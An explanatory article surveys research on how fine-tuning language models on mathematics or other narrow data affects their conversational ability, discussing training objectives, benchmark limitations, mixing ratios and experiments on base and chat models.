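# Fine-tuning on mathematics or other narrow data and its effect on general conversational ability

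## What narrow fine-tuning is and how conversation is scored

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. It is narrow when the examples come from one subject or task. For example, a developer might take a chat model, which already follows instructions and holds a conversation, and train it on several thousand solved word problems. The model will probably solve more word problems afterwards, but it may get worse at other tasks, such as writing an email. Researchers have tried to measure this effect, and their results range from almost no decline to a severe one, depending on the starting model, the data, the training method and the test.

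Two published cases come close to this one. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to mathematics problems, then asked it to write an email telling the user's boss that the user was quitting. The reply repeated "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "Wait" many times, words a model writes while reasoning through a problem. However, that model had never been a chat model. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, started from chat models but trained them on short factual answers instead of mathematics. When asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote, one of these models wrote 155 words before the training and eight afterwards: "Please go and vote in the upcoming election."

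### The training objective

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A base model tends to continue a prompt rather than answer it. In an example from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a base model given "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" may carry on with "Give me a recipe for cake". A chat model has been trained further on instructions and suitable replies. That training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. SFT is also the usual method for narrow fine-tuning.

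With $k$ training examples, each a prompt $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, SFT looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

The inner sum runs over the tokens of the answer. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the prompt and the part of the answer before it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss; one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3. (Some teams, Shi and colleagues among them, average over the tokens of each answer instead of summing.)

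Every term in this formula contains a prompt from the training set. If the set holds only word problems, no term depends on how well the model writes emails. But the same weights produce both the solutions and the emails, so training on the problems also changes the emails. Reinforcement learning and other on-policy methods, which train on text the model itself has just written, use a different objective, but it can also leave out email entirely.

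### What makes data narrow

Training data can be narrow in subject, prompt form, answer format or answer source, and each of these can vary independently. GSM8K, the best-known mathematics set, has varied problems but solutions in a similar format. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) hired people to write its 8,500 grade-school problems, avoided problems that share a template, and let the writers explain their work in their own style. Sample problems concern batches of cookies, the revenue from selling milk, and the number of sodas left after a party. The solutions consist of a few short steps in English, with each calculation repeated inside double angle brackets for a calculator program, followed by a final number.

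A fine-tuned model can keep the answer format of its training data even when a request is about something else. Hewitt and colleagues trained a base model on 1,000 GSM8K examples and then gave it ordinary requests. Most replies looked like normal answers, except that they ended in four hash signs and a whole number, as GSM8K solutions do.

Other mathematics datasets differ in the form and source of their solutions. *TinyGSM* (2023) pairs problems in the style of GSM8K with Python solutions, all generated by GPT-3.5-turbo. Huan and colleagues took their solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and kept only those that reached the correct result. They made two versions, one with that model's "thinking" mode on and one with it off. "Fine-tuned on mathematics" can therefore mean that a model learned to imitate a four-line calculation, a computer program or a long reasoning trace with exploration,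 checking and backtracking. There is no reason to expect all of these to have the same effect on how a model writes an email.

Fine-tuning on uniform prompts can make a model treat unrelated messages as part of the task. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three chat models to estimate the nutrients in a meal from an English description. Because every training prompt described food, one of the resulting models answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value. On average, the models recognised requests unrelated to food 98.8% of the time before training and 22.6% afterwards. When the meal description was in another language, the share of replies in that language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%.

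Mixed data combines narrow examples with general instructions or conversations in the same training run. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, combined an augmented version of GSM8K, a set of programming exercises and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and a chatbot. Not all studies use "mixed" in this sense. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (2025) mixes mathematics with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so its data covers two narrow tasks and contains no conversation.

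### Losing an ability and never gaining it

"Forgetting" often refers to two different problems. A chat model may lose conversational ability when it is fine-tuned, which researchers can test by comparing it with the original chat model. Or a base model trained only on mathematics may never become conversational, which they can test by comparing it with the same base model trained on general instructions.

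A narrowly fine-tuned model can be compared with the model it started from or with one given general instruction training, and confusing the two comparisons can reverse a conclusion. Hewitt and colleagues compared their models with a version of the same base model that had general instruction training, and had a language model pick the better of each pair of replies. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. The base model, Llama-2-7B, won 2.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 23.7% after training on GSM8K. Training on mathematics therefore raised the win rate about tenfold, and the shortfall from 50% reflects conversational ability the model never acquired. Someone who saw only the 23.7% figure might conclude that the training had ruined the model's conversation. The same caution applies to the results of Dong and colleagues, who also started from base models.

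Base and chat models are less distinct than they used to be. Hewitt and colleagues note that developers increasingly put instruction data into pretraining, so recent base models already have some conversational ability, which fine-tuning can reduce. For example, Huan and colleagues used Qwen3-14B-Base, which before fine-tuning passed 69.2% of IFEval, a test of whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. After SFT on long reasoning traces, it passed 42.3%.

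A model may also keep an ability but not use it. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) sorts its tests by what a model can do when prompted ideally, what it does by default, and how reliably it follows instructions about form. A model that writes eight-word letters by default may well be able to write long ones, but users won't get them unless they find a prompt that works.

### Tests of mathematics

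GSM8K is also used as a test, with about 1,000 problems held back from training. The other common tests are MATH and AIME, which *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes. MATH is often used in a 500-problem selection that covers seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus. AIME is an American competition with 30 problems in each year's test set. Scoring compares the final answer with a key, so, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct.

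In-domain gains are thus easier to measure than conversational ability, but AIME measures them only coarsely. One more correct answer raises the score by about 3.3 points, as *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) notes, so small differences in a single run mean little. The strongest models also score close to the maximum. Most of the 19 recent models in *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) solve 28 or 29 of the 30 problems. Fine-tuning experiments tend to use weaker models, which still have room to improve. Qwen3-14B-Base, for example, solved 13% of AIME 2024 before Huan and colleagues trained it.

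### Tests of conversation

No program can decide whether an email is good, so two of the most common tests use a model judge, a language model that scores or compares replies. MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), has 80 questions, each with one follow-up. The questions fall into eight categories of ten, including writing, roleplay, mathematics, reasoning and coding. An average over all eight can hide a loss in writing, since a model may gain as many points on the mathematics questions as it loses on the writing questions.

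AlpacaEval gives the tested model and a reference model the same fixed set of 805 instructions, and reports how often the judge prefers the tested model's reply. Interpreting this win rate requires knowing the reference model. The standard version uses GPT-4 Turbo, but the 23.7% that Hewitt and colleagues report is against a small model from the tested model's family.

Model judges agree with people fairly well. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other. The experiments also revealed biases. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. When they padded answers by rewording a list and inserting the copy above the original, two of the three judges preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and the third, GPT-4, did so 8.7%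 of the time. Judges also seemed to favour their own writing, but there was too little data to be sure. Judges have improved since 2023, but *Judging the Judges* (2026) still finds systematic biases that can distort rankings, and a preference for long answers that varies by model family. Scores from studies that use different judges are therefore hard to compare.

Length is the bias that matters most for narrow fine-tuning, because narrow fine-tuning changes how long a model's replies are. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that the same model won 22.9% of its comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from which model wrote the reply, how its length compares with the rival's, and how difficult the instruction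 is. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate for replies of equal length. With this correction, the win rates were 41.9% for the concise prompt and 51.6% for the detailed one, and the rank correlation with human voters' ranking of models rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The length correction may not suit a model whose replies are too short. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the median reply to IFEval prompts shrank from 190 words to 20. Without the correction, such a model may lose points merely for being brief, but with it, the model may not lose points even for a letter too short to be useful. Dubois and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and added a small penalty on the length term so that nobody can raise a score by cutting bad answers short.

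IFEval scores responses with a program instead of a judge. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts around 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, or a title in double angle brackets. Some prompts ask for emails, including a long, funny one to a friend in at least 20 sentences. The program counts the sentences but doesn't check whether the email is funny. *LIFT* (2026) observes that the metric doesn't measure the main task at all. A model that puts the required postscript in bold fails the strict version of the test, so Zhou and colleagues added a looser version that strips such formatting before checking. Developers can also train models for the test, and *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) reports that most models overfit to a small set of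 checkable constraints. Frontier systems now score in the high eighties and nineties, according to *ELBench* (2026).

*CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) is the most conversational of these benchmarks and perhaps the easiest to misread. It contains 8,000 conversations in which one person asks another an average of 15 questions about a short passage. Many questions make sense only given earlier ones ("Who?", "How many?"). The model receives the earlier questions with their correct answers, so its own mistakes don't carry over into later answers. The reference answers average 2.7 words, and the original scoring measures word overlap with them. If the reference is "Three", the correct reply "She planned to have three visitors" scores about 0.29 out of 1.

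Such scoring may explain why CoQA results differ so much between studies. In Huan and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B-Base scored 10.0 on CoQA, and 1.7 after SFT on long traces. Tang and colleagues, who tested models fine-tuned on programming, report an average of 95.9 for the parent models and 62.2 after fine-tuning. It is hard to believe that a modern model understands only a tenth of the questions about a children's story. More likely, the low scores largely reflect the form of the answers. If so, the fall from 10.0 to 1.7 is weak evidence of lost comprehension.

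Many studies do not measure dialogue at all. Thede and colleagues tabulated 13 earlier studies of forgetting after further training: nine tested factual knowledge, two tested instruction following, and none tested whether a model keeps to its commitments over several turns. Studies of mathematics training often omit dialogue too. *MathAgent* (2026) tests general ability through reasoning, programming, knowledge and truthfulness, and finds only slight declines outside programming. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* reports a fall from 81.0% to 16.5%, but in natural language inference rather than dialogue.

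Knowledge tests are a poor substitute for tests of conversation. Zheng and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, did not effectively distinguish chat models from the base models behind them, although users strongly preferred the chat models. Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowered IFEval scores by 44.9 points on average but MMLU scores by only 0.4. They scored MMLU by the probability the model gave to each option, so the model never had to write anything. On reasoning tasks that required writing, the share of replies from which their program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

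A steady IFEval score does not show that fine-tuning left a model's other abilities intact. Thede and colleagues trained an 80-billion-parameter chat model on a mixture of legal and general data. Its IFEval score rose by 0.7% and its knowledge score by 0.4%, but its measure of stability across languages fell by 16.4%.

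## Experiments that compare math-only data with mixed data

Researchers test how training data affects conversational ability by comparing copies of one model trained on different data. One copy gets only solved mathematics problems, and another gets the same problems plus conversations. If everything else stays the same, any difference comes from the added conversations.

### The LLaMA experiments

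The best-known comparison is now mostly of historical interest because its models are so old. Dong and colleagues ran it in 2023 on Meta's LLaMA base models, released early that year, using the versions with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Their mathematics set contained about 110,000 solutions to the 7,500 training questions of GSM8K, or roughly 15 different solutions per question. Their code set contained 20,000 programming exercises from Code Alpaca, and their conversational set contained 86,000 exchanges from ShareGPT.

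The researchers trained each model for three epochs on one dataset or a combination of datasets. They measured its accuracy on GSM8K, the percentage of HumanEval's 164 programming problems it solved, and its MT-Bench score, for which GPT-4 rated replies from 1 to 10. Each table cell gives the scores of the 7B, 13B and 33B models, in that order.

| Training data | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
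| Conversations only | 11.10 / 14.02 / 26.06 | 10.42 / 16.40 / 24.30 | 5.88 / 6.13 / 6.63 |
| Mathematics only | 49.10 / 51.40 / 57.91 | 6.71 / 12.80 / 15.50 | 2.53 / 2.54 / 3.18 |
| Code only | 4.51 / 5.15 / 6.06 | 18.40 / 17.10 / 26.82 | 4.30 / 3.53 / 4.18 |
| All three mixed | 47.53 / 50.94 / 56.69 | 14.63 / 19.50 / 18.90 | 5.76 / 5.73 / 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then conversations | 31.39 / 39.12 / 47.27 | 15.85 / 20.12 / 24.80 | 5.72 / 5.93 / 6.73 |
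| Code and mathematics mixed, then conversations | 32.60 / 40.48 / 44.24 | 15.24 / 18.30 / 24.40 | 6.02 / 5.93 / 6.43 |
| Two-stage recipe | 41.92 / 46.47 / 56.36 | 17.68 / 19.50 / 25.00 | 6.08 / 6.03 / 6.73 |

Adding the other two datasets to the mathematics data lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score by 1.57 points and raised its MT-Bench score by 3.23. The 13B model lost 0.46 points on GSM8K and gained 3.19 on MT-Bench, and the 33B model lost 1.22 and gained 2.89. The GSM8K drops are small enough that they may be due to chance. The test has 1,319 questions, so 1.57 points is about 21 questions, and a score near 48% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Still, the GSM8K score fell at all three sizes.

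The mathematics-only run used 110,142 examples, and the mixed run used the same examples plus 106,082 others. The table's results therefore apply to a developer who can train on almost twice as much data. For a developer who can't, a smaller mixture from the same experiments is more informative. It contained a quarter of each dataset, about 54,000 examples in all, and the 7B model trained on it scored 41.98 on GSM8K and 5.48 on MT-Bench. Most of the drop in the GSM8K score came from having fewer mathematics solutions, since the same quarter of the mathematics data gave only 43.37 when used alone.

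The table also does not show that mathematics data destroyed conversational ability, because LLaMA was a base model and Dong and colleagues report no MT-Bench score for it before fine-tuning. Newer base models may respond differently. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics alone raised its IFEval score from 54.8% to 63.4%.

Adding mathematics and code also lowered conversation scores, and the drop was greater in larger models. Compared with training on conversations alone, the full mixture scored 0.12 points lower on MT-Bench at 7B, 0.40 lower at 13B and 0.56 lower at 33B. Dong and colleagues suspected that the datasets conflict where they overlap, because ShareGPT contains many exchanges about code and mathematics in a style unlike that of the specialised sets. When they removed those exchanges, leaving 63,000 of the 86,000,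 the 7B mixture scored 49.05 on GSM8K and 5.80 on MT-Bench. These scores fit their explanation, although the improvement in mathematics is again about as large as the statistical error.

### How many conversations a model needs

Conversation and mathematics respond very differently to more data. Dong and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on fractions of each dataset separately, with these results:

| Fraction of the dataset | Mathematics solutions | GSM8K | Conversations | MT-Bench |
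|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.70 | 336 | 4.00 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.71 | 1,344 | 5.11 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.90 | 5,378 | 5.61 |
| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.37 | 21,515 | 5.85 |
| All | 110,142 | 49.10 | 86,060 | 5.88 |

The MT-Bench score rose by 1.11 points between 336 and 1,344 conversations, but by only 0.77 points over the next 64-fold increase in data. GSM8K accuracy was still rising at the end, gaining 5.7 points from the last fourfold increase. The 33B model's MT-Bench score rose more abruptly, from 2.3 with 336 conversations to 5.99 with 1,344, and reached 6.63 with the full set. MT-Bench scores probably rise fastest at first because the pretraining data already contains many letters, explanations and dialogues, so a base model needs examples mainly to learn to produce such text in reply to a request.

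*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with more than 1,000 models fine-tuned from 12 base models on ten datasets. In the three base models for which the researchers varied the amount of data, 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over 1,000. The content of the data mattered more. The two mathematics datasets mainly raised mathematics scores, while Alpaca and UltraChat, which contain general requests and replies, improved scores on most of the 12 benchmarks, including MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

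### Amount and ratio

If about a thousand conversations are nearly enough to teach conversational ability, adding more mathematics may not reduce it. Dong and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of conversations at 1,344 while increasing the mathematics and code from 508 examples to 130,164, which cut the conversations' share of the mixture from 73% to 1%. The 7B model's MT-Bench score stayed between 5.07 and 5.17, while its GSM8K score rose from 18.27 to 47.68. With all 86,060 conversations in the mixture, the MT-Bench score also changed little, staying between 5.76 and 5.84.

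Cutting the number of conversations from 86,060 to 336 while keeping all the mathematics and code data lowered the MT-Bench score from 5.76 to 4.69, but the GSM8K score stayed between 47 and 49. The researchers concluded from this that the amount of each kind of data matters more than the ratio between them.

Training on a mixture with only 0.26% conversations gave a score of 4.69, compared with 2.53 for mathematics alone. The 336 conversations don't account for all of this difference, because the mixture also contained 20,000 programming exercises, and training on those alone gave 4.30. Dong and colleagues did not test mathematics and code together without conversations, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the conversations and how much from the code. They also ran these series only on the 7B model, in which the full mixture did the least harm to conversation. A small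 share of conversations might be less adequate in a larger model.

The finding also offers little guidance to a developer with a fixed training budget. In that case, more mathematics means fewer conversations, and choosing the ratio is the same as choosing the amounts. Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, studied this situation. They compared 21 mixtures of general instructions, mathematics and code at budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens, on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They modelled the loss on held-out examples from domain $i$ as

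$$L_i \approx C_i\left(N_i + k_i\,(N-N_i)^{\alpha_i}\right)^{-\beta_i} + E_i$$

Here $N$ is the total number of training tokens, $N_i$ is the number from domain $i$, and the other symbols are constants fitted from small training runs. The term with $k_i$ converts data from other domains into an equivalent amount of data from domain $i$. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the fitted $\alpha_i$ was 0.53 for instructions and 0.45 for mathematics. Quadrupling the data from other domains therefore only about doubles the equivalent amount for either domain. Because $\beta_i$ is positive, each additional token from the domain itself also helps less than the one before.

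Under this model, the best mixture is the one in which moving a token from one domain to another would not lower the total loss. The model predicts that the best proportions change as the budget grows, because the domains reach diminishing returns at different speeds, and the proportions also changed in the experiments. Mathematics data reduced the total loss least and instruction data most, partly because better instruction following also lowered the loss on mathematics and code.

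Li and colleagues measured how well a model predicts held-out text, which is only loosely related to how well it follows requests. They applied their method to the data collection from *Tulu 3* (2024), about half of which is mathematics, and gave the mathematics a smaller share. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the new proportions had a slightly lower average loss than one trained on the original ones, but it scored 48.2% on IFEval, compared with 54.5%. The researchers suspect the score was lower because they had to repeat examples of precise instruction following several times, since the new proportions required more of them than the collection contained.

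### Training order and the two-stage recipe

Dong and colleagues also trained the 7B model on the datasets one after another, in all six orders, and found that the last dataset had the most influence. When conversations came last, MT-Bench scores were 5.65 to 5.72, but GSM8K fell to about 30, compared with 49.10 after training on mathematics alone. When mathematics came last, GSM8K was 48.21 and MT-Bench was 4.59 or 4.70. MT-Bench scores were lowest when code came last, at 3.68 and 3.79.

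One of these orders comes close to fine-tuning a chat model on mathematics, because the model trained on conversations first, then code, then mathematics. After the first stage, it was in effect the conversation-only model, which scored 5.88. After the last stage, it scored 4.59. The model therefore forgot some of the conversational ability it had gained, although the code training may have caused part of the loss of about 1.3 points. It still conversed much better than the base model trained only on mathematics.

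Dong and colleagues proposed dual-stage mixed fine-tuning to avoid both kinds of loss. The model first trains on all the mathematics and code, then on all the conversations plus a small sample of the specialised data. When that sample is 1/256 of the specialised data, it adds 430 mathematics solutions and 78 programming exercises to 86,060 conversations.

Adding those 508 examples to the same two stages raised the 7B model's GSM8K score from 32.60 to 41.92. In the 33B model, GSM8K rose from 44.24 to 56.36 and MT-Bench from 6.43 to 6.73. The examples are very unlikely to have taught the mathematics from scratch, since training the 7B base model on 430 solutions alone had brought it to only 12.70. More likely, they kept the model using what it had learned in the first stage. If so, much of the mathematics that seemed lost after sequential training was still present in the model.

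The recipe produced better conversation but weaker maths than mixing everything in one run. At 7B it scored 0.32 points higher on MT-Bench and 5.61 points lower on GSM8K. The trade-off was much better at 33B, where it gained 0.66 points on MT-Bench and lost only 0.33 on GSM8K. The balance between the two abilities depends on the size of the second-stage sample. Raising it from 1/256 to 1/4 increased the 7B model's GSM8K score from 41.92 to 48.37 and lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.08 to 5.69. GSM8K scores varied little with which examples were sampled, ranging from 41.31 to 42.03 across three random draws.

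### Starting from a chat model

Most developers who want a conversational mathematics model would start from a chat model, which can already converse. *MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on about 540,000 mathematics examples. Another version added 53,000 general instructions to these examples, and a third added both those instructions and 50,000 general dialogues. A further version combined the mathematics examples with about 147,000 dialogues about mathematics, which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote for the purpose.

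The tests are conversations about GSM8K problems. In one, the user asks a question and then two follow-ups that build on it, and the model has to work from its own earlier answers. In another, the user presents a wrong solution, and the model has to notice the mistake, explain it and correct it. In a third, the model has to write a new problem similar to a given one. GPT-4 scored the last two tasks from 1 to 5. The table shows percent accuracy on the three questions and the instruction-following scores for the other two tasks.

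| Fine-tuning data | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Error analysis | Problem writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mistral-7B-Instruct) | 32.06 | 20.40 | 13.70 | 3.50 | 4.44 |
| Mathematics | 70.20 | 32.31 | 24.60 | 2.18 | 3.54 |
| Mathematics, instructions | 70.73 | 40.59 | 27.74 | 2.34 | 4.08 |
| Mathematics, instructions, general dialogues | 71.79 | 39.22 | 27.36 | 2.31 | 4.39 |
| Mathematics, mathematics dialogues | 71.02 | 41.02 | 27.97 | 3.40 | 4.70 |

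Training on mathematics alone improved accuracy on the first question and both follow-ups, but accuracy still dropped steeply after the first. Liang and colleagues compare this drop with what would happen if every question were equally hard and a wrong answer always made the next one wrong too. A model that gets 70.2% of first questions right would then get 49.3% of second questions right (0.702 squared), but the mathematics-only model got only 32.3% right. The original chat model got 20.4% right, more than the predicted 10.3%. The comparison is crude because the follow-up questions were meant to be harder. Stronger evidence comes from adding general instructions to the training data, which raised accuracy on the second question by 8.3 points and left accuracy on the first almost unchanged.

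The mathematics-only model got worse at tasks where the user wanted something other than a solution. When asked to find the error in a wrong answer, it tended to approve the answer and stop. Adding general instructions and dialogues raised its problem-writing score from 3.54 to 4.39, almost the original level, but raised its error-analysis score only from 2.18 to 2.31. Only the mathematics dialogues restored both. Adding general conversation is therefore not always enough, and the added examples may need to resemble the requests that the model has become worse at handling.

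Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemma-7B, and error analysis showed the same pattern. The score was 3.07 before training, 1.69 after training on mathematics alone, 2.05 with general instructions and dialogues added, and 3.43 with mathematics dialogues. But Gemma's problem-writing score rose slightly after training on mathematics alone, from 3.09 to 3.24.

Some features of the study weaken its conclusions. GPT-4 wrote some of the mathematics dialogues and scored the replies, which may have favoured the models trained on those dialogues. The main text names Mistral-Instruct as the starting point, but the appendix mentions only "Mistral-7B", which could mean the base model. If training started from the base model, the low error-analysis score would partly reflect ability that the model never acquired. Because every test concerns mathematics, the results don't show whether the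 model could still write a letter or give advice.

### How little added data prevents forgetting

*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, a more recent study by John Graham Reynolds, measured retention at several mixing ratios. It used a much smaller model, Flan-T5-Base, which has 250 million parameters and had already learned to follow instructions for many tasks. The mathematics data consisted of one-line equations such as "Solve 24=1601c-1605c for c." The other task was natural language inference rather than conversation, with three possible labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. Reynolds trained the model once at each ratio.

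| Mathematics to language inference | Mathematics accuracy | Language-inference accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1% | 81.0% |
| Mathematics only | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| 15:1 | 11.7% | 83.8% |
| 7:1 | 11.7% | 84.5% |
| 3:1 | 11.7% | 85.6% |
| 1:1 | 12.0% | 86.2% |

When the model was trained only on mathematics, its language-inference accuracy fell below 40% within the first 1,000 training steps and ended at 16.5%, lower than the 33% or so expected from guessing among the three labels. The model had probably stopped producing valid labels for many of the sentence pairs, perhaps giving numbers instead, so the drop is weak evidence that it had become worse at understanding the sentences.

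With 15 mathematics examples for each language-inference example, accuracy rose above its starting level. The added examples came from the training set of the task that Reynolds tested, which makes the gain less surprising. They were also numerous. At about 6% of the mix, they totaled roughly 78,500 over three epochs of 392,702 mathematics examples. The error-analysis scores in *MathChat* suggest that a developer who adds general conversations can't expect the same protection for every kind of request.

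The results are also weak evidence that mixing in other data does not hurt performance in mathematics. The model solved only about 12% of the equations in every run that included mathematics, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Reynolds notes that a 780-million-parameter version of the model reached 90.8% on the same type of equation after training on two million examples. A model that learns the task that well would be a better test of whether mixing slows learning.

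### Newer mixing experiments

Several newer experiments compare mathematics with broader data but measure reasoning instead of dialogue. *CHIMERA* (2026), one of the few that hold computation equal, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model already trained to reason at length, either on problems from many subjects or on the mathematics problems alone. The mathematics-only version did as well or better on competition mathematics and worse on science and general expert questions.

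*PRISM* (2026) compares math-only data with mixed data during mid-training, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Training on mathematics alone raised an 8-billion-parameter base model's average mathematics score from 8.95 to 36.43, and adding code and science data raised it to 48.75. On GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, the score fell from 22.56 to 17.34 with mathematics alone and rose to 29.12 with the full mixture. Guessing gives a score of 25, and the model was already below that before mid-training, so the fall to 17.34 is poor evidence that it lost scientific knowledge.

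*NebulaExp-8B* (2026) reports that mixtures of mathematics, code and science produced higher average reasoning scores than any single subject, and that the best mixture was 60% mathematics. The search for the best mixture had at first limited the mathematics data because it led the model to format its programs badly. Adding code examples largely fixed the formatting, and the model could then benefit from more mathematics.

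Developers of general chat models have produced evidence closer to conversation. The *Tulu 3* team removed one component of its training mixture at a time. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, slightly lowered most scores and affected AlpacaEval the most. Removing the mathematics data substantially lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports that too large a share of long reasoning traces made the model worse at following instructions, so the team adjusted the mix of long traces, direct answers and instruction-following examples.

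Mixing in general data also reduces chat models' loss of general ability in domains other than mathematics. Shi and colleagues, who trained chat models on new facts, cut the average drop on general benchmarks from 28.1 to 2.4 points by also training the models on their own answers to general instructions. In the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model for product recommendations, IFEval accuracy fell from 81.5% to 75.6% with general data in the mixture and to 23.3% without it.

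## Experiments that train untuned models on a single task

The LLaMA experiments lack a score from before the training, which researchers need to measure how narrow training affects a base model's conversation. Other researchers have tested base models before and after training on one narrow task. In most of these experiments, the models became better at answering ordinary requests.

### Five narrow datasets

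Hewitt and colleagues used two base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B. Llama-2 is stronger, but Meta may have included instruction data in its pretraining. OLMo's developers did not intentionally include any. The researchers trained a separate copy of each model on each of five datasets: 1,000 GSM8K math problems, 374 short requests for Python code, 571 poems, 1,000 recipes and 1,000 chess games. Each chess prompt gives the two players' ratings, and the answer lists the moves.

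The researchers compared these copies with a version of each base model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with good replies. The table shows how often the judge preferred the narrowly trained model's reply to the LIMA-trained model's, after AlpacaEval's correction for length. Each figure for a trained model is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of about one point or less.

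| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| GSM8K | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Training on mathematics raised the win rate most in both models, although its lead over poetry in Llama-2 is too small to mean much. Every dataset except chess raised the win rate well above the base model's.

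The replies were still often poor. When the researchers asked how US states got their names, the model trained on recipes began with a hyphen, as all its recipes do, and then listed states with the origins of their names. Another model wrote fluently but wrongly that Kentucky was named after a "Col. James Kent", and the chess model answered with the moves of a chess game.

### Why narrow training can help

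Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model has already learned which replies suit which requests, but gives all such replies too low a probability to produce them. To test this, they trained models on only the replies from LIMA, a method they call response tuning, so the models saw good replies but not the requests they answered. The Llama-2 model trained this way still won 43.3% of its comparisons with the one trained on complete LIMA examples, and the OLMo model won 43.7%.

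The researchers also checked two simpler explanations. About a tenth of the LIMA replies begin by restating the request, which could reveal the missing request to the model. OLMo still won 43.3% of the time after the researchers rewrote those openings. The markers that label the user's and assistant's turns might also have prompted chat-like behaviour, but Llama-2 won 41.8% of the time when neutral letters replaced them. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes a similar experiment that omits both the request and the user's marker, and reports that its models also learned to follow instructions.

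Another test compared probabilities directly. The researchers took a request $x$, its proper reply $y$, and a reply $y'$ that belongs to a different request. They then checked how often

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

The untuned Llama-2 gave the matching reply a higher probability than a reply to a different request in 80.4% of pairs, compared with 77.4% for the version trained on LIMA. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% untuned and 74.3% tuned. The base models therefore matched replies to requests about as well as the tuned ones did. A base model can pass this test and still fail to answer, because some other text may be more probable than either reply. Given a request for a tiramisu recipe, it may rank the recipe above a travel plan but rank a request for a cake recipe above both.

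If this explanation is right, the GSM8K examples made unhelpful continuations less likely, which let the models use a conversational ability they had already learned in pretraining.

### When the training format takes over

Training on a single task could also have made the models perform that task in response to everything. To examine when this happened with the GSM8K model, Hewitt and colleagues converted texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. They measured how closely each LIMA instruction resembled the GSM8K problems and whether the model's reply was more like a GSM8K solution or a general reply.

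When an instruction closely resembled a word problem, the reply followed the GSM8K style, including its notation for calculations. For most other instructions, the only clear sign of the training was the stray hash signs and number at the end. The researchers judged this pattern by eye from a plot, so they did not establish how similar an instruction must be for the style to take over. The pattern suggests that testing a model on a few unrelated prompts can make it look more general than it is, because the narrow style appears mainly in replies to requests close to the training data.

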